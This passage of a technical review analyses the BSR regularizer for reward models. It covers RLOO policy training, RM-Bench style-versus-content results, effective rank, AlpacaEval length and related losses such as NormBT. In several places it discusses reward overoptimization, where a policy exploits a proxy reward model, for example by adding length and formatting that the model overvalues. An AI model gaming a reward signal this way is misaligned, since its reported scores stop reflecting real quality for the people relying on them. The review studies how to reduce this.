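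How each loss centres the rewards could also explain the results, without reference to norms. BT-DR and BT-Norm both favour rewards that are symmetric around zero within each pair, and do worst. The BT loss and BT-Hinge leave each pair's average reward free and perform similarly. BSR constrains only the average over a batch and does best. Perhaps forcing a common zero point on every prompt is harmful, while loosely constraining the overall average is useful. Five losses are too few to choose between this explanation and the one based on norms.

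Measuring the norm dispersion of every reward model would show more directly whether the more dispersed ones generalize worse. Hong and colleagues report norms only for BT and BSR, so their results don't show whether BT-DR dispersed the norms or BT-Hinge restrained them. BT-DR and BT-Norm also lowered in-domain accuracy, by an average of 0.9 and 2.8 points, so part of their failure is that they fit ArmoRM's preferences less well in general.

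Hong and colleagues also did not test an ensemble or the text-generation regularizer of Yang and colleagues, so their experiment does not show how BSR compares with the main earlier remedies.

### Training a policy against each reward model

In the next experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters for five epochs against the BT reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B. They repeated the training with the BSR version and used ArmoRM to score the policies during both runs.

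The algorithm was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, proposed as a simpler replacement for PPO. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. A response that beats this average becomes more likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. The reward already includes the KL penalty:

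R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π is the current policy, π_ref the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues set β to 0.05 and sampled two responses per prompt.

The rewards from both reward models rose during training. ArmoRM's scores rose in both runs through the first half, but in the second half they stagnated for the policy trained on BT rewards and kept rising for the policy trained on BSR rewards. The late difference is modest, since the plot for the second half covers only 0.85 to 1.00 on a normalized scale. The gold reward in the BT run also didn't clearly fall, unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Still, the BT run shows a mild case of the older kind of overoptimization, because the proxy reward rose while the gold reward stagnated, and BSR appears to have prevented this.

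Hong and colleagues suggest that the BT model gives a poor signal for high-reward responses because those responses tend to have large hidden-state norms. They do not report norms for the policy's own responses, so this explanation remains a guess.

### What a shift or a change of scale does in RLOO

BSR moves the average reward towards zero, and it would be natural to suspect that the policy benefits from this directly. RLOO rules that out. With two responses, the update for one prompt is

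½ (R₁ − R₂) (∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x))

Adding a constant to both rewards for a prompt leaves R₁ − R₂ unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. Centring a BT model's rewards afterwards would therefore not change what the policy learns. Any benefit from BSR must come from the differences between rewards for the same prompt, either because those differences are more accurate or because they have a different scale.

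Scale does not cancel. If every reward is s times as large, the training objective becomes

s · (average reward) − β · KL = s · [average reward − (β/s) · KL]

Doubling the rewards at a β of 0.05 gives the same optimal policy as leaving them unchanged and lowering β to 0.025. Two reward models that rank every response identically can therefore produce different policies if one spreads its rewards more widely, because the wider spread makes the penalty for moving away from the starting policy weaker relative to the rewards.

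Reward scales can differ greatly between models. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining the internals of reward models, reports a scale of 4 to 10 units for a widely used model called Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. The two models in this experiment probably have much closer scales, since their average rewards rose by similar amounts. But averages over a training run do not show the typical difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, which is what matters here. Ahmadian and colleagues found RLOO less sensitive to β than RAFT, a method that fine-tunes the policy on its best-scoring responses, so the problem is less worrying but still present.

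The comparison would be fairer if both reward models were rescaled to the same spread within prompts and the gold reward were plotted against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did. Hong and colleagues plot it against training time, so the two policies may have moved different distances from their starting point by the time ArmoRM scored them.

The result could also be due to chance. Hong and colleagues mention four seeds for the reward models but no repeated RLOO runs, and their plots compare a single run for each reward model. They also chose Qwen2.5 3B, the model for which BSR had its largest accuracy advantage when both prompts and responses were new. The two Qwen2.5 1.5B reward models were almost equally accurate, so training policies against them would help show whether BSR has any benefit beyond higher accuracy.

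## Public benchmarks and tests by other researchers

In their final experiment, Hong and colleagues applied BSR to the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B and used public benchmarks instead of the gold model. They trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork AI, described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). ArmoRM, the earlier gold model, still influenced the training data, because its scores determined the chosen and rejected responses in about 70% of these pairs.

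### How RM-Bench separates content from style

The main benchmark, RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a reward model scores correct content above attractive presentation. It contains 1,327 prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote both responses to most prompts, so the pairs differ little in fluency. In chat, for example, the wrong response is a correct one with factual errors added.

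Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Matching every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, three of each kind:

- **Easy:** the right response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

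In some hard chat comparisons, a correct answer of about 40 tokens is paired with a wrong one of about 490. Thirteen of the 20 best reward models in the team's ranking scored below 50% on hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

### Less weight on style

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (Skywork's model) | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| BSR, λ = 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
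| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

As λ grows, accuracy rises on hard comparisons and falls on easy ones, while the overall score changes little. Hong and colleagues take the hard results as a sign that BSR captures subtle differences between responses. But at the highest λ, accuracy falls by 1.5 points on normal comparisons, which contain the same subtle errors without the distraction of style.

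A simple model helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose that the right response has an average lead of a from its content, that the more elaborate response gets a bonus of s, and that the remaining variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The expected accuracies are

easy = Φ(a + s), normal = Φ(a), hard = Φ(a − s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Better discrimination means a larger a, which raises all three. Less reliance on style means a smaller s, which lowers easy accuracy and raises hard accuracy.

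Normal accuracy gives the content lead, a, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy gives the style bonus, s. For the BT model, a is 0.64 and s is 0.63. For BSR at λ = 0.01, a is 0.60 and s is 0.38, so the style bonus shrinks by almost 40% and the content lead by about 7%. At λ = 0.001, the reductions are about 21% and 2%. These figures are rough because the calculation combines four very different subjects, but they suggest that the BSR reward model is less sensitive to style and no better at recognizing correct content.

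That can still be useful, because a reward model that overvalues style is easy to exploit. A policy can add length and formatting more easily than it can become more accurate. Hong and colleagues also cite the RM-Bench team (Liu, Yao and colleagues) as finding that hard accuracy best predicts a policy's performance. The team's main analysis gives this only moderate support. Benchmark scores correlated with policy performance at 0.55 (p = 0.07) across just four reward models. Those scores combined hard accuracy for mathematics and safety with normal accuracy for code.

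High accuracy on hard comparisons can also come from the opposite bias, toward plain answers. SOLAR-10.7B, another model in the ranking, scores 69.4 on hard comparisons and 57.5 on easy ones, which suggests this bias. A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same on both. BSR at λ = 0.01 narrows the gap between easy and hard accuracy from 41 points to 26.

Hong and colleagues claim in their abstract that BSR improves on the best 8B reward models by more than 5% on complex tasks. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, BSR is 7.9 points more accurate than Skywork's model at λ = 0.01 and 4.3 points more accurate at λ = 0.001, the setting they chose for policy training. However, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, another 8B model in the RM-Bench ranking, already scored 53.0 on these comparisons, which is 2.7 points below BSR at λ = 0.01 and 0.9 points above it at λ = 0.001.

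### The missing control

The BT model in this comparison is a checkpoint Skywork had already released. The training recipes differ in more than the penalty, although Hong and colleagues label the checkpoint λ = 0, which implies that only the penalty differs.

| | Skywork's BT model | BSR models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished chat model | Llama-3.1-8B base model after one pass of chat training |
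| Passes through the preference data | Up to 2, with early stopping | Not stated |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Warm-up, then linear decay |

The BSR model with the weakest penalty partly makes up for the missing control. Its easy, normal and hard scores are all within one point of the Skywork model's, so the other differences in training seem to matter little on RM-Bench. Each tenfold increase in λ from the weakest penalty raises hard accuracy and lowers easy accuracy. Sampling error on hard accuracy is at most about 1.6 points, even if a model always gets all three hard comparisons for a prompt right or all three wrong. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the shift, although a matched BT run and several seeds would strengthen the case.

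The next two results have no such check, because they compare only Skywork's model with a BSR model.

### Effective rank

Hong and colleagues also looked for overfitting in the hidden states. They used effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of vectors really uses. To calculate it, stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix and find its singular values, which measure how far the data extend along a series of perpendicular directions. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

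effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j)

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Singular values of 9 and 1 give an effective rank of only 1.38, because the larger one makes up 90% of their sum.

| Reward model | Training data | RM-Bench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 23.34 | 33.76 | +10.42 |
| BSR | 33.45 | 33.59 | +0.14 |

The two models are almost identical on RM-Bench, but the BT model represents the training data in about ten fewer directions. Hong and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the BT model has learned a compact arrangement of its training examples that does not carry over to new data.

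That is plausible, but the different training recipes could also explain the gap. If the BSR model made only one pass through the data, it had less opportunity to compress its hidden states. RM-Bench also differs from the training data in subject, style and number of examples, all of which can affect effective rank. Unused Skywork pairs would have made a better comparison. Either way, the compression did not lower the BT model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench.

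Effective rank is also weak evidence about norms. It is calculated from each singular value's share of the total, so doubling the length of every hidden state leaves it unchanged. It depends mostly on how the hidden states are spread across directions, so the result fits an explanation based on direction at least as well as one based on norm dispersion.

### AlpacaEval and response length

Hong and colleagues then used RLOO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against each 8B reward model, with λ = 0.001 for BSR. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares each policy's responses to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

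| Policy | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with BT rewards | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with BSR rewards | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract reports a 7% increase in win rate and a 40% reduction in length. The 7% is relative to the BT policy's win rate, and the absolute gain is 0.61 percentage points, or about five prompts. The BSR policy's reduction in length is 40% relative to the starting model and 39% relative to the BT policy.

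A win rate of 9% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about √(0.09 × 0.91/805), or 1 percentage point. Both policies answered the same prompts, which makes the difference between them somewhat more precise than it would be with separate prompts. But their results would need a correlation of about 0.95 for a gain of 0.61 points to reach two standard errors. Hong and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so the win rates don't show that BSR produced a better policy.

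The reduction in length is much too large to be sampling error. It also fits the RM-Bench results, since training pushes a policy less toward elaborate answers when the reward model gives them a smaller bonus. But training with BT rewards also shortened the responses slightly, while more than tripling the win rate, so this run shows no sign of the runaway growth in length that overoptimization can cause.

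Reward scale may explain part of the difference between the policies. During RLOO training, the plotted rewards range from about −11 to −5 for Skywork's model and from −1 to 1 for the BSR model, but both runs use the same KL penalty strength. If those ranges reflect the typical differences between responses to the same prompt, the penalty was about three times weaker relative to the rewards for the BT policy.

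### NormBT and an independent test of BSR

Xie and colleagues (ICML 2026) appear to have run the only independent test of BSR. Their main interest was their own method, NormBT, which is based on the same observation about representation distance, though they drew a different conclusion from it.

For a single pair, the size of the BT gradient across all the model's parameters θ is

(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) · ||∇_θ(r_w − r_l)||

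The left-hand factor is the prediction error, and the right-hand factor measures how strongly the margin responds to changes in the parameters. Under a smoothness assumption, Xie and colleagues show that this sensitivity is at most a constant times the representation distance, ||h_w − h_l||. Consistent with this, they found that gradients grew with distance among pairs with nearly the same prediction error. The correlation between distance and sensitivity was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter chat model from Google.

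A pair of responses with similar hidden states tends to produce a weak update even when the model ranks them wrongly. One example is a pair of programs that differ in a single variable name, which makes one of them wrong. Of the four RewardBench categories, reasoning had the smallest hidden-state distances and gradients.

NormBT gives close pairs more weight:

loss = −w · log σ(r_w − r_l), with w = μ / (||h_w − h_l|| + ε)

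Here μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training treats w as a constant, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing the weight. If μ is 20, a pair at distance 5 gets a weight of 4 and a pair at distance 40 gets a weight of 0.5. Two pairs with the same prediction error then change the reward head by the same amount. The running average keeps the weights stable as distances drift during training. Without it, the average RewardBench score fell from 73.57 to 67.78.

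Both teams see representation distance as a source of problems, and Xie and colleagues call their observations consistent with the earlier finding that its growth can be harmful. But they disagree about how it does harm. Hong and colleagues think growth over time spreads the norms and makes the model overconfident, while Xie and colleagues focus on unequal distances between pairs at any given moment, which let obvious contrasts outweigh fine distinctions. NormBT does not keep distances from growing, because μ grows with them, and its explanation does not involve norm dispersion.

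For the comparison with BSR, they trained gemma-2b-it on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data.

| Method | Average | Reasoning | Safety | Chat-Hard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormBT | 73.57 | 80.71 | 77.97 | 39.80 | 95.81 |
| BT + gradient clipping | 72.69 | 77.96 | 77.57 | 39.69 | 95.53 |
| BT + LayerNorm | 72.25 | 73.22 | 79.46 | 41.34 | 94.97 |
| BT | 72.25 | 75.41 | 77.97 | 40.35 | 95.25 |
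| BT + BSR | 72.23 | 74.40 | 78.92 | 40.35 | 95.25 |

BSR left the average score unchanged, raising safety by about a point and lowering reasoning by about a point. (Hong and colleagues also saw a small loss in mathematics on RM-Bench, from 62.1 to 60.1 at λ = 0.01.) Scores on both chat categories were identical with and without BSR, which suggests that the penalty may have been too weak to change the model much. Xie and colleagues do not report their λ, so readers cannot tell whether the penalty was strong enough for a fair test of BSR.

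Random variation between runs could also obscure a modest effect. In a separate experiment with 40,000 pairs and five seeds per method, NormBT beat the BT loss by an average of 1.46 points, with a standard error of 0.61. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the difference between two single runs. The BSR result comes from a single run, so it cannot rule out a one-point gain or loss.

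The test is also limited to one small model and to RewardBench, which does not separate style from content as RM-Bench does. Xie and colleagues used RM-Bench only to compare NormBT with a BT baseline. NormBT raised hard accuracy from 29.5 to 32.5 and normal accuracy from 59.5 to 60.7, but lowered easy accuracy from 84.6 to 83.8. Unlike BSR at λ = 0.01, NormBT improved normal accuracy, which may mean it recognizes correct content slightly better.

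The LayerNorm result bears more directly on the norm hypothesis because LayerNorm rescales every hidden state to the same length, apart from learned factors, before the reward head. This should remove most of the norm dispersion in the head's input, yet the average stayed at 72.25. Gemma models already end with RMSNorm, so there may have been little dispersion left to remove. But the Llama and Qwen models on which Hong and colleagues based their hypothesis also end with RMSNorm.

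### Related losses and later citations

Other researchers have tested losses that resemble BSR or its rivals. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, reports tests of what appears to be Eisenstein and colleagues' pair penalty, with weights from 0 to 0.1. The team left the penalty out of its default recipe.

Before BSR existed, Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared eight losses on a 27-billion-parameter model. The Bradley-Terry (BT) loss had the highest RewardBench average, 93.8. The hinge loss, which stops widening a margin once it reaches a target, scored 93.3. This is slight evidence against the idea that widening margins without limit harms reward models, at least on this benchmark.

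Cross-entropy, which consists of only the two terms that BT-DR adds to the BT loss, came last with 87.6. Compared with the BT loss, it lowered chat accuracy from 95.8 to 74.9 but raised safety accuracy from 92.0 to 94.0. A zero point shared by all prompts may suit safety better than chat, because responses to safety prompts are often either acceptable or unacceptable, while chat responses are usually only better or worse than one another. Reasoning accuracy fits this pattern less well, since it fell by 1.6 points.

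*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), which shares two authors with the BSR paper, takes another approach to overoptimization, using a reward model that adapts its scores to example comparisons placed before the prompt. It cites the BSR paper for the claim that reward models are prone to overoptimization and for how to initialize the reward head. It does not test BSR or measure hidden-state norms, and its BT baseline is again Skywork's released model.

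Their new penalty acts on the margin, which BSR leaves free. It pulls the predicted preference towards uncertainty. If κ is the penalty's effective strength, Hong, Tang and Wang prove that the loss is lowest when the preference probability is

(1 + 1/κ) / (2 + 1/κ)

At κ = 0.1 this is 11/12, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.4. Beyond that point, a wider margin raises the loss, unlike with the BT loss.
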